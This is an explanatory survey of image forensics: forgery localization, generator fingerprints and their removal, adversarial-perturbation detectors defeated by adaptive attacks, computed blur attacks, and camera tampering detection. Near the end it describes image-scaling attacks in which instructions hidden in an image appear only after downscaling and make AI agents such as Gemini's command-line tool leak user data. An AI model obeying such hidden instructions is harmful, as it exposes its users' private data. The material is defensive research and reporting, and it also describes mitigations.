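Noise and compression traces change abruptly at the edge of a pasted object, and the edge may look too sharp. Forgers therefore often blur copied regions, as Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Object-level Copy-Move Forgery Image Detection based on Inconsistency Mining*.

Blurring the join makes the change gradual, which hides it from viewers and from detectors that rely on unnatural edges. But like any software blur, it removes grain, weakens the camera's other traces, and moves JPEG values away from multiples of the first quantization step. This leaves a thin band with less noise than the areas on either side. Adding grain can restore the noise level but not the compression history.

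A thin band is easy to miss. A band five pixels wide fills only part of an 8 by 8 block, so the block's noise estimate mixes smoothed and untouched pixels. Smaller blocks would separate them better but make each estimate less certain. Xiang and Acuna combine several residuals because each is sensitive to different edits. One of their filters is the second difference used in the sharpness scores, with its sign reversed, so it responds to both missing detail and missing noise in a blurred area.

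### False alarms on unedited pictures

VidalMata and colleagues tested the ten detectors on edited images from NIST's 2018 forensics challenge and on unedited web photographs and video frames. The table shows results for six of the detectors. AUC measures how well a detector separates edited from untouched pixels, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The last two columns show the approximate average score each detector gave to pixels in unedited images, where 100 would mean that it rated every pixel as certainly edited.

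| Trace used | AUC, 757 edited images | AUC, 236 edited images | Suspicion, web photographs | Suspicion, video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG grid (BLK) | 59.1 | 58.1 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| JPEG step sizes (DCT) | 59.2 | 54.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 |
| Error level analysis | 56.2 | 53.9 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| Demosaicing (CFA1) | 55.5 | 54.9 | 57.3 | 64.4 |
| Noise level (NOI2) | 54.4 | 52.2 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Trained network (ManTra-Net) | 63.0 | 67.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 |

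None of them located edits well. The demosaicing detector did worst on the video frames, probably because compression had damaged the mosaic.

VidalMata and colleagues conclude that noise is the most dependable of these traces. They base this on NOI2's loss of 5.5 per cent on the larger edited set, where loss is the average difference between the detector's map and the correct one. But only about 6 per cent of the pixels in that set were edited, so a map that marked nothing would have a loss of about 6 per cent. NOI2 raised few false alarms mainly because it marked very little, and its AUC was close to that of random guessing.

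### Learned residuals

Researchers can train a network to extract whatever distinguishes one camera's processing from another's, instead of choosing a trace by hand. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) trained a network on pairs of image patches to produce similar residuals when both came from the same camera and different residuals when they didn't. The network's output, also called a noiseprint, is an image-sized pattern that retains traces of the camera model but little of the scene, and an inserted object tends to interrupt that pattern.

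A noiseprint identifies a camera model, whereas the sensor's fixed pattern identifies a single device. A noiseprint therefore can't reveal an object pasted from another phone of the same model unless the object's position or processing has disturbed the traces. However, the examiner needs no other photographs from the camera, and the scene interferes less with a noiseprint than with the sensor pattern. *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, found that noiseprints located forgeries better than a method based on the sensor pattern.

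Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, extended this idea to what happens after a photograph leaves the camera. Their network, Noiseprint++, learned from 24,757 unedited photographs by 1,475 camera models. During training, the researchers resized, compressed and adjusted the pictures in 512 different combinations. Two patches match only if they share the camera model, the position in the frame and this editing history. For each patch i, the training minimises

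−log( Σ e^(−s(i,j)) over matching patches j, divided by Σ e^(−s(i,j)) over all other patches j )

where s(i,j) is the squared distance between two residuals. Suppose a patch has one match and nine non-matches, all at a distance of 1. The fraction is then 0.1 and the loss 2.3. If training moves the non-matches to a distance of 5, the fraction rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15.

TruFor passes this residual and the picture itself to a second network, trained on edited and unedited images, which gives every pixel an anomaly value a between 0 and 1. Because unusual but untouched areas can also score high, another part of the network estimates how far to trust each value. Its training target is

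t = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g · a

where g is 1 for edited pixels and 0 for the rest. An untouched pixel with an anomaly value of 0.9 has a target of only 0.1, so the network learns to distrust false alarms of that kind. TruFor combines both maps into a single score for the image.

With a fixed threshold, TruFor had an average F-score of 0.70 for locating edited pixels across eight image collections. The next best method, CAT-Net v2, scored 0.60, and the original Noiseprint scored 0.33. For detecting whether an image had been edited at all, TruFor had a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent across seven collections, compared with 65 per cent for the next best method. If TruFor's error rate were the same for edited and unedited images, it would wrongly flag 22 per cent of unedited images, far too many for a platform with millions of uploads.

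### After Facebook and WhatsApp

Guillaro and colleagues also tested edited images that had been through Facebook and WhatsApp. The table gives F-scores for two of the collections, along with the scores for the original files. IF-OSN is a detector designed for images from social networks.

| F-score | CASIA, original | CASIA, Facebook | CASIA, WhatsApp | DSO-1, original | DSO-1, Facebook | DSO-1, WhatsApp |
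|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| CAT-Net v2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| IF-OSN | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

After images were sent through WhatsApp, TruFor's score barely fell on CASIA but dropped by half on DSO-1. Image size probably explains much of the difference. CASIA's images are typically 384 pixels wide, so there is no reason to shrink them for upload, while DSO-1's are typically about 2,000 pixels wide. Modern phone photos are larger still, so the DSO-1 result is the better guide to real uploads.

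A further experiment on 1,000 edited web images compared three versions of the network, trained on the learned residual alone, the picture alone, and both together. On the edited files as first saved, their F-scores were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.98, respectively. After the files were resized and recompressed, the scores fell to 0.65, 0.76 and 0.77. The residual alone had outperformed the picture alone on the original files, but after re-encoding it did worse, and combining it with the picture raised the F-score by only 0.01.

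A detector in that position has to rely on visible oddities, such as an odd outline or an object that doesn't suit the scene. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for this weakness, with 47,747 sets of images from four AI editors. Each set includes a plausible and an implausible replacement in roughly the same place, made by the same editor with the same settings. A detector that finds the implausible edits much more often is probably responding to the content of the scene rather than traces of editing.

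### Edits that redraw the whole picture

All the methods for locating an edit assume that the rest of the photograph is original. Many AI editors break this assumption, even when the user asks for a small change. They convert the photograph into a compact numerical code, alter the code, and decode all of it into a new picture. The original Stable Diffusion, for example, reduces the 192 colour values in each square of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers, which is too few to preserve sensor noise. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) explains that decoding changes every pixel, including those outside the area the user selected, and destroys the noise statistics that detectors use.

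Some programs then paste the new area back onto the original photograph. This leaves a boundary between camera pixels and generated ones, so the older methods still apply. In *TGIF2* (2026), the detectors CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion performed decently when the program had replaced an object and pasted the result back. Detectors performed poorly when the program had regenerated the entire image, because the traces no longer differed between edited and unedited areas.

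*LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) contains 231,000 images from four editors that follow written instructions. Existing detectors performed significantly worse on these edits. Detectors also adapted poorly from one editor to another. *ManipShield* (2025) describes the commercial editors GPT-Image and NanoBanana as making global edits, so these widely used tools may be among the hardest cases.

Training on regenerated images might help. *Learning Universal Features for Generalizable Image Forgery Localization* (2025) provides 177,680 inpainted images, all left as the program produced them. But a detector trained on such images might not learn to find the area with new content. *DiffusionPrint* warns that decoding shifts the frequency content of the whole picture, and that detectors tend to respond to this shift instead. Such a detector could correctly report that an AI program had processed a photograph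 of a damaged car, but not whether the program had removed a dent or only brightened the sky. An insurer might have no way to find out without the original photograph or a signed history of its edits.

### Fingerprints of image generators

When a generator produced the whole image, an examiner can at least try to identify which one. Generators leave faint regularities in their output, and researchers have adapted the sensor-pattern test to find them. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the examiner computes a fingerprint for each generator and correlates it with the residual of the questioned image.

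In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested how well such fingerprints withstand attempts to remove or forge them. They first trained 14 fingerprinting methods to identify which of 12 generators had made an image of a face. Removal succeeds if the method picks any wrong generator, and forgery only if it picks the one the attacker has chosen.

Yao and Juarez distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. With white-box access, the attacker has the fingerprinting system and can calculate which pixel changes mislead it. In the first black-box setting, the attacker knows only which generators the system distinguishes, and trains a substitute system on their images, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the real one. In the second, the attacker knows nothing about the system and applies ordinary edits (noise, blur, JPEG compression or resizing). At every level,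 Yao and Juarez kept the changes small enough to be hard to see.

White-box attackers removed the fingerprint from more than 80 per cent of images for 11 of the 14 methods. Attackers using a substitute system succeeded on more than half of the images for nine methods. This figure slightly overstates their success, because Yao and Juarez tried six versions of the attack on each image and counted a success if any worked. An attacker who can't check the result wouldn't know which version to use.

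The next table shows how often a single ordinary edit removed the fingerprint, for five of the methods. The percentages cover only images that each method had identified correctly before the edit.

| Basis of the fingerprint | Accuracy without attack | Removed by blur | Removed by JPEG | Removed by resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a network (Wang20) | 98.5 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 49.0 |
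| JPEG-type wave patterns (Giudice21) | 94.9 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 81.2 |
| Decline of fine detail (Dzanic20) | 79.0 | 90.6 | 48.3 | 98.6 |
| Noise residuals (Marra19a) | 66.7 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Distance from real images (Song24-RGB) | 63.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Resizing (here, shrinking the image slightly and enlarging it again) defeated six of the 14 methods on more than half of the images. Blur defeated five methods that often, and compression defeated none that often. Wang20's results varied so much between training runs that blur probably removed nearly every fingerprint in some runs and hardly any in others, so their average is a poor guide to any one system.

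The two most resistant methods in the table are also the least accurate, and Yao and Juarez found a similar tension between resistance and accuracy across the whole set. They suggest that noise residuals resist ordinary edits because such edits rarely remove all of the residuals' structure. White-box attackers still removed the noise-residual fingerprint every time.

Forgery was harder. Attackers using a substitute system never succeeded on more than 26 per cent of images, but those with white-box access succeeded on at least 97 per cent for four of the methods. In those cases, someone could make an image appear to come from a company whose generator did not produce it.

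The study measured only whether a method identified the right generator. Yao and Juarez point out that an image can no longer be traceable to its generator and still be recognisably synthetic. TV Technology made the results sound broader by reporting that removing a fingerprint makes it difficult to conclude whether an image is AI-generated. It also reported that the strongest attackers had full access to the generator, but they had full access to the fingerprinting system, and no attacker had internal access to a generator. The generators all produced small pictures of faces, 256 pixels wide, so the percentages may differ for larger and more varied images.

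*SPRINT* (2025) proposes keeping part of the attribution system secret so that attackers can't calculate how to mislead it. Secrecy alone doesn't protect a fingerprint from blur or resizing, because these attacks worked in the Edinburgh tests without any knowledge of the method.

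## Can adversarial changes be detected when the attacker knows the detector?

The strongest attacks on generator fingerprints worked by calculating which pixel changes would mislead the fingerprinting system, a technique already developed to create adversarial perturbations against image classifiers. An examiner can describe in advance how a blur filter or a pasted object disturbs a camera's traces. A perturbation is harder to describe because the attacker can choose from an enormous number of small changes and take the detector into account.

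### How small changes add up

Write C(x) for the model's answer to an image x. The attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. Researchers often measure size as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or as the largest change to any one value. If an attacker changes 100 values by 2 levels each, the Euclidean distance is 20 and the largest change is 2.

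Random noise does much less harm than an adversarial change of the same size because its effects mostly cancel. Suppose a model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 colour values, and changing any value by one level moves the score for "cat" up or down by 0.001. Randomly changing every value by one level typically moves the score by about 0.4. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change to raise the score, it rises by about 150. Real networks are more complicated, but their gradients show which direction raises the score at each value.

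Perturbations also affect models that answer in words. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that perturbations nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests with BLIP-2, a multimodal research model.

### Comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

A perturbation depends on many coordinated changes, so simplifying the picture slightly may break it up while leaving the real content recognisable. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector on this idea in *Feature Squeezing*. It runs the model on the image as received and again on simplified copies. For photographs, one copy has only 32 levels per colour instead of 256, another has passed through a median filter, and in a third the software has averaged similar patches. The detector compares the model's probabilities for the original, p, with those for each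 copy, q:

score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The detector flags an image if its highest score exceeds a threshold, which was 1.2128 for ImageNet photographs. The table gives worked examples for three invented pictures of a dog, each with one simplified copy.

| Picture of a dog | Prediction as received (dog, cat, fox) | Prediction after simplifying | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20 | Accepted |
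| Strongly perturbed | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.40 | Flagged |
| Weakly perturbed | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.70 | Accepted |

The score is twice the probability that moves from one label to another, so the detector flags a picture only when more than 61 per cent of the probability moves. In the last row, simplifying the picture corrects the label from cat to dog, but the shift is too small for the detector to flag it. A lower threshold would catch this picture but also flag more unmanipulated ones.

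On ImageNet, the detector caught 85.9 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of untouched photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the researchers lowered the false-positive rate to 1.3 per cent, and the detector then caught only 61.9 per cent of successful attacks.

Performance also varied with the attack. On ImageNet, the detector caught 91 to 100 per cent of perturbations from the most refined methods, but only 43 and 64 per cent from two of the oldest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the older methods make larger changes, which slight smoothing can't undo. None of these attackers knew about the detector.

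### Pixel statistics and internal features

Other detectors look for a property that separates perturbed images from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that some of the apparent properties came from the test images.

One detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across ordinary images to those that vary least. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbed images contained unusually large amounts of the last patterns. This happened because the pixels around the border of an ordinary MNIST image are almost always black, and a perturbation tends to lighten them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no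 detectable difference between ordinary and perturbed images.

They also tried a general statistical test that compares two sets of images. It failed to distinguish 100 perturbed digits from ordinary ones, and failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. A platform usually has to judge one upload at a time, which is harder.

A classifier's internal features might be more informative than its pixels. The last layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, F(x), that reflects its content. If the model calls a picture a cat, its features should lie close to those of real cats. One detector measures this with

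density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖F(x) − F(s)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over n training images s with the predicted label and σ sets how fast closeness fades. With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.02. A low density suggests that the picture doesn't belong with its label.

The density measure worked on digits, but on CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of the perturbed pictures had a higher density than their originals. The attack had moved their features well inside the wrong class, where the pictures looked more typical than unaltered photographs.

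Another way to use the network's internals is to run the same image repeatedly, switching off different random parts of the network each time, much as SER-FIQ does to score the quality of face images. The label should stay the same across runs for an ordinary image but vary for a perturbed one. When the attacker was unaware of it, this detector caught 95 per cent of perturbations on CIFAR-10, the best result among the ten detectors on those images.

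### Attacks that include the detector

An adaptive attacker treats the detector as one more thing to optimise against. Carlini and Wagner did this by searching for a changed image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (M(x′) + D(x′))

Minimising the distance between the original and altered images keeps the change faint. M falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer, and D falls as the detector becomes less likely to flag the image. The constant c sets the balance between fooling both systems and keeping the change faint. The form of D varied between detectors, and choosing it well was the hard part. With suitable choices, the attacks defeated all ten detectors.

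The table shows three examples. The sizes are average Euclidean distances, so they show how much more an attacker had to change to fool the detector as well as the model.

| Detector | Caught, attacker unaware (per cent) | Change that fools the model alone | Change that fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network trained on perturbed digits | 98 | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads internal layers, CIFAR-10 | 81 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
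| Random switching-off, digits | 75 | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The detector that reads internal layers was already weak, because it flagged 28 per cent of ordinary images in order to catch 81 per cent of adversarial ones. The detector that randomly switches off parts of the network was the most resistant of the ten tested. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large as would otherwise be needed, but people still couldn't see them. On images of digits, the changes needed to defeat either this detector or the density measure were close to noticeable.

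The detector that randomly switches off parts of the network still caught 60 per cent of the images in the first attack designed to defeat it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for a change that fooled many randomly reduced versions of the network at once, and this attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. A researcher who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Surviving one adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly when the detector's inventors designed the attack.

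Blurring the image before classifying it gave no protection against an attacker who knew about the blurring. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square corrected 80 per cent of the weaker perturbations from an unaware attacker. But the network's own layers perform the same kind of calculation, so an attacker can treat the averaging as an extra first layer. Once the attack included this layer, the change needed to fool the network was no larger than without blurring.

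Attacks can succeed even when the detector is kept secret. Carlini and Wagner split the digit dataset in half, trained one protected model on each half, and calculated perturbations using only the first model. These perturbations fooled the second model 98 per cent of the time. They had to be larger than those needed by an attacker with full access, but only 4 per cent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model under the same conditions.

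Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which was not among the ten, on images of digits against an attack that other researchers had designed to defeat it. The attack succeeded on 68 per cent of images when any wrong answer counted. Many of the altered digits were visibly strange, and when Xu's team limited each pixel's change to 30 per cent of the brightness range, the success rate fell to 1 per cent. Without that limit, randomly varying the cut-off between black and white reduced the rate from 68 to 17 per cent, but it rose to 46.5 per cent when the attacker planned for several cut-offs.

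These results are encouraging only for digits. Images of digits are nearly black and white, so simplifying them hardly affects the prediction, and the detector could use a threshold of 0.0029. The threshold for photographs was about 400 times higher, so simplifying a manipulated photograph can change the prediction far more before the detector flags it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) also found that stronger versions of existing attacks readily passed the combined detector with little visible distortion.

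A deployed service might still notice an attacker's failed attempts. Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 25 per cent of unsuccessful perturbations on ImageNet. If each result were independent, ten failed attempts would raise at least one alarm 94 per cent of the time, but ten ordinary photographs would also do so 58 per cent of the time because of false positives. A single alarm is weak evidence against an account, so the service would have to look for an unusually high rate of alarms over many uploads.

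### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector's option to refuse to answer gives it less of an advantage over a classifier than it seems to.

Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance of 8 around a photograph of a dog. This means it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and it either labels each altered version within that distance "dog" or rejects it. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that cannot reject images and is robust up to a distance of 4.

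The classifier receives an altered photograph x̂ at most 4 away from the original x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct and the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within 4 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original photograph lies within that range. It may find a different image x′ instead, but

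d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4 + 4 = 8

so x′ is still inside the region where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The classifier therefore answers "dog" in every case.

The argument works for any distance ε, so a detector robust up to ε yields a classifier robust up to ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse, with a similar construction. The mathematics resembles that of error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

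Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because searching every nearby image would take too long. The result is useful mainly for checking claims about detectors. There is no known way to make a classifier much more robust by giving it more computing time when it runs, so if a detector's published results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, those results are probably too optimistic.

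Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed, including feature squeezing. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied a classifier with at least 67 per cent accuracy under attack, while the best real classifier reached 54 per cent at half the distance. Another detector's results implied 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 30 per cent for the best real classifier. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and some of those who tried adaptive attacks had probably made them too weak.

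The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. Resisting changes twice as large is a real advantage, and detectors with mathematical guarantees achieve about what the theorem predicts. One detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37 per cent against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, close to the 39 per cent a classifier had against changes of up to 4. Both figures are too low for a system that people rely on.

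### Blur computed to cause an error

The detectors above look for something added to an image. An attacker can also cause an error by choosing how to blur it, as Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. Their program separates the main object from the background, shifts each in many small steps, and takes a weighted average of the resulting images, so the blur looks like motion during the exposure. It adjusts the directions, distances and weights until the model makes a mistake. The program uses one blur kernel for the object and another for the background, because a separate kernel for every pixel fooled the model more often but looked like noise.

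The computed motion blur fooled Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, on 65.6 per cent of the test images. Ordinary Gaussian blur of comparable strength fooled it on 34.7 per cent and defocus blur on 30.0 per cent, so roughly half of the effect required no calculation. Conventional perturbations fooled the same model more often, with several methods exceeding 97 per cent. The computed blur fooled models that the attacker had not used in the calculation on only 30 to 34 per cent of images.

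In *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) studied bokeh, the soft background blur in photographs. Their program blurs a sharp photograph according to a depth map, and the attacker alters the map instead of the photograph. ResNet50, another common classifier, recognised 92.3 per cent of the sharp test images and 86.4 per cent after ordinary bokeh, but only about 4 to 5 per cent when the depth maps were altered. Other models still recognised roughly 67 to 80 per cent of the images made to fool ResNet50.

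The bokeh result may have less to do with blur than it seems. Huang and colleagues changed the depth values by less than 1 per cent of their range, which would hardly affect the blur from a real lens. But their renderer is a neural network, and it may have turned these changes into faint patterns in the pixels. If so, the pictures would contain something close to a conventional perturbation, which a perturbation detector might catch.

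Computed motion blur should be much harder for such detectors to catch. Feature squeezing flags an image when smoothing it changes the model's prediction, but slight smoothing does little to a picture that is already blurred. A median filter, for example, leaves a steady rise in brightness along a row of pixels unchanged. The prediction would therefore stay wrong and the detection score would be low, though reducing the number of colour levels might still change the prediction. A test for excess fine detail should also fail, because blur removes fine detail. The performance of feature-space detectors is harder to predict because it depends on where blurred pictures fall among the training images.

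Neither study tested a detector on its images, so these are expectations. The nearest measurement is Guo and colleagues' test of HGD, a defence that tries to remove perturbations before classification. Computed motion blur still succeeded on 31.0 per cent of images, compared with 2.1 to 9.7 per cent for three conventional methods. This supports the idea that defences against added noise miss blur, but the support is weaker because plain Gaussian blur succeeded on only 16.9 per cent and TIDIM, a newer kind of added perturbation, succeeded on 38.3 per cent. TIDIM calculates the perturbation over many shifted copies of the image, which probably makes it smoother and so harder for HGD to recognise.

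Measures of image quality were also little help in detecting computed motion blur. Guo and colleagues scored their images with BRISQUE, a no-reference measure that rises as an image departs from the statistics of natural scenes. The score rose with the attack's success rate for conventional perturbations but stayed low for the blur.

A detector could deblur the image instead of smoothing it and check whether the prediction changes. DeblurGANv2, a restoration network, reduced the success rate of blur computed to fool Inception-v3 from 65.3 to 31.4 per cent, so the prediction must have changed on at least a third of the images. But it also reduced the errors from uniform motion blur, from 36.4 to 15.2 per cent. The detector would therefore also flag many ordinary photographs of moving objects, because deblurring would change their predictions too.

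The tests for missing grain are more promising, because computed blur is added in software. They have to run on the file as the user uploaded it, before the system shrinks it for the classifier. They would not help against blur made by moving a real camera along the computed path, which Guo and colleagues also tried.

Training a classifier on images blurred by software can reduce the errors that blur causes, without a detector. When Guo and colleagues added 200,000 such images to one classifier's training set, its error rate on a separate set of motion-blurred images fell from 73.0 to 53.2 per cent.

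### Why the theorem does not cover blur

Tramèr's proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the size of a sticker-like patch on an image fails this requirement. The amount of blur fails it too, because a filter can blur a sharp number plate into a smudge, but more blurring cannot turn the smudge back into the plate.

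The search is the step that fails. When the detector rejects a blurred image, the classifier could search still blurrier versions. The detector's guarantee covers these because they are all blurred versions of the original, but the original is not among them, and the detector may reject every one. The classifier could instead search the sharper images that would produce the same blurred image. These include the original, but also images of other plates, which the guarantee for the original does not cover.

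Detection can be much easier than classification. For example, suppose half the permitted blur is enough to turn a 3 and an 8 into the same smudge. A detector that accepts only sharp digits will reject every smudge and never give a wrong answer. No classifier can label the smudge correctly in both cases, however much computing time it has, because the two pictures are identical.

The theorem would apply again if the change were measured as the Euclidean distance between the sharp and blurred pictures, but only to detectors that resist every change of that size. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that resists only blur, which is a weaker requirement.

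The detector in the example can safely reject all blurred images because every unaltered digit is sharp. Many unaltered photographs are blurred, however, and Tramèr counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error. A system can protect itself from strong blur by rejecting strongly blurred images, but it will also reject unaltered photographs that are just as blurred. This policy doesn't protect against computed blur mild enough for the image to be accepted.

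### Pictures that change when the system shrinks them

Image-scaling attacks exploit the software that resizes a picture before the model receives it. Suppose an upload measures 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, the model takes 224 by 224, and the software shrinks the upload by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction. The model then receives only one pixel in 100. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the model's whole input while leaving 99 per cent of the upload unchanged. The attacker needs to know the shrinking method and the final size, but nothing else about the model.

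A defender can expose the change by shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the upload. Take a row of 12 pixels with a brightness of 200, in which an attacker has set every fourth pixel to 0. If the system keeps those pixels, the shrunk row is completely black, and so is the enlarged one. Nine of the 12 pixels now differ from the upload by 200, which gives a mean squared error (MSE) of 30,000. The usual measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

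PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

which is about 3 decibels here. An ordinary photograph also loses some detail, but if its pixels typically differ by 10 levels, the ratio is about 28 decibels. A low ratio therefore suggests an attack.

In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared this method with several others on ImageNet photographs. They set each method's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Half of the test images were attacks, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

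| Accuracy (per cent) | Whole picture replaced | Small area changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge and compare (PSNR) | 98.5 | 49.7 |
| Look for regular peaks in the frequencies | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Repair the sampled pixels and compare small areas | 96.5 | 76.4 |

The frequency method works because the altered pixels are evenly spaced, which produces peaks at positions the defender can calculate from the two image sizes. The repair method replaces each pixel the system will sample with a value estimated from its neighbours, then checks how much the pixel has changed.

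Quiring and colleagues found that the ranking reversed against adaptive attackers. The frequency method failed, while methods that compare pixels remained reliable when the attack replaced the whole picture. Knowing the detector helps the attacker little here, which is rare, because the upload must resemble its shrunk version to pass the comparison but look different from it for the attack to work. Similarly, altering the neighbouring pixels to defeat the repair method makes the hidden picture visible.

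Attacks that exploit image shrinking are simpler to prevent than to detect. If the system averages all the pixels in each area as it shrinks the picture, a few altered pixels no longer control the result. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that only some common shrinking methods were vulnerable by default. In its tests, smoothing during shrinking removed the threat but reduced performance by a couple of per cent.

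Deployed products were still vulnerable years later. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on systems including several of Google's Gemini products, Google Assistant and Genspark, an AI agent. The company hid written instructions in an image, and they became legible only after the system shrank it. In tests on systems including Gemini's command-line tool, the model followed the instructions and sent out the user's private data. SecurityWeek points out that users of such tools may never see the shrunk image.

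Hidden text may be harder to detect than a replaced picture. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, the researchers placed their changes mainly in dark parts of the image. A few words in a dark corner alter only a small area, and comparing whole pictures did no better than guessing when only a small area was altered. Comparing separate areas should work better, though at 76 per cent accuracy the repair method would still miss many attacks.

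CyberInsider reports that Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that the system never has to shrink them. If shrinking is unavoidable, Trail of Bits advises showing users the image the model will receive and asking them to confirm sensitive actions. Any automatic filter should also examine the shrunk image, since a filter that checks only the original upload may find a harmless photograph.

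## Can a camera tell that someone has covered, defocused or shaken it?

A security camera that has watched the same car park for months has thousands of earlier pictures of it, so software can compare each new frame with the normal view. A platform usually has only the uploaded file to examine. The comparison matters most when someone interferes with the camera, because the image is then a genuine recording with normal noise, demosaicing and compression.

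*A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) divides tampering into covering a camera, putting it out of focus and turning it away. Large sites have too many cameras for staff to check by hand. Mantini and Shah put the number at 1,500 or more for a large university, 3,000 or more for an international airport and well over 5,000 for a large casino.

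### Comparing frames with a reference

Most of the methods in the survey compute certain features of the new frame and measure how far they are from the features of a normal one:

R = D(T(I), F(I_ref))

The software extracts features from each new frame and uses reference frames to predict what those features would normally be. It flags possible tampering when the distance between the extracted and predicted features passes a threshold.

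Software can detect most cases using three kinds of image feature. Edges fade when the lens is out of focus and vanish when it is covered. The histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness level, becomes narrow when a hand or a coat of paint fills the view. To check alignment, the software finds distinctive points, such as the corners of windows, and looks for them in the reference image. If most have moved by the same amount, the camera has turned.

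Some methods summarise the histogram by its entropy,

E = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of pixels at brightness k. Entropy is 0 for a completely black frame and 8 for a frame in which all 256 levels are equally common.

Daylight changes the scene from hour to hour, so many systems update the reference with a moving average:

Ē(t) = α · Ē(t − 1) + (1 − α) · E(t − 1)

Here E is the feature measured in each frame, such as the amount of edge detail, and Ē is its reference value. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly the reference changes.

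### One defocus event

*Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (Hagui, Mahjoub and Boukhris, 2016) describes a simple rule for detecting defocus. The software uses the discrete cosine transform to split the frame into wave patterns, then counts the fine patterns with nonzero strength. It reports defocus if the count falls below 70 per cent of its value in a clear first frame.

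Suppose a camera with 640 by 480 pixels overlooks a car park. The finest quarter of the spectrum contains 76,800 patterns, and on a clear afternoon 40,000 of them have nonzero strength, which puts the threshold at 28,000. Someone then turns the focus ring, and the count falls to 18,000, below the threshold.

The software then checks the other features. The asphalt is still dark and the sky still bright, so the histogram has hardly changed, which means nothing is covering the lens. The software finds fewer distinctive points, but the remaining ones are where they used to be, so the camera has not turned. A lorry passing close to the camera could also hide the detail for a few seconds, so the software waits. If the count is still below 28,000 after, say, half a minute, it alerts an operator and shows the frames from before and after the change.

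The rule works only if the software rounds weak patterns to zero. Sensor noise gives nearly every pattern some strength, so without rounding the count would barely depend on focus. At night the camera amplifies the noise along with the signal, so the count could stay high even when the lens is out of focus.

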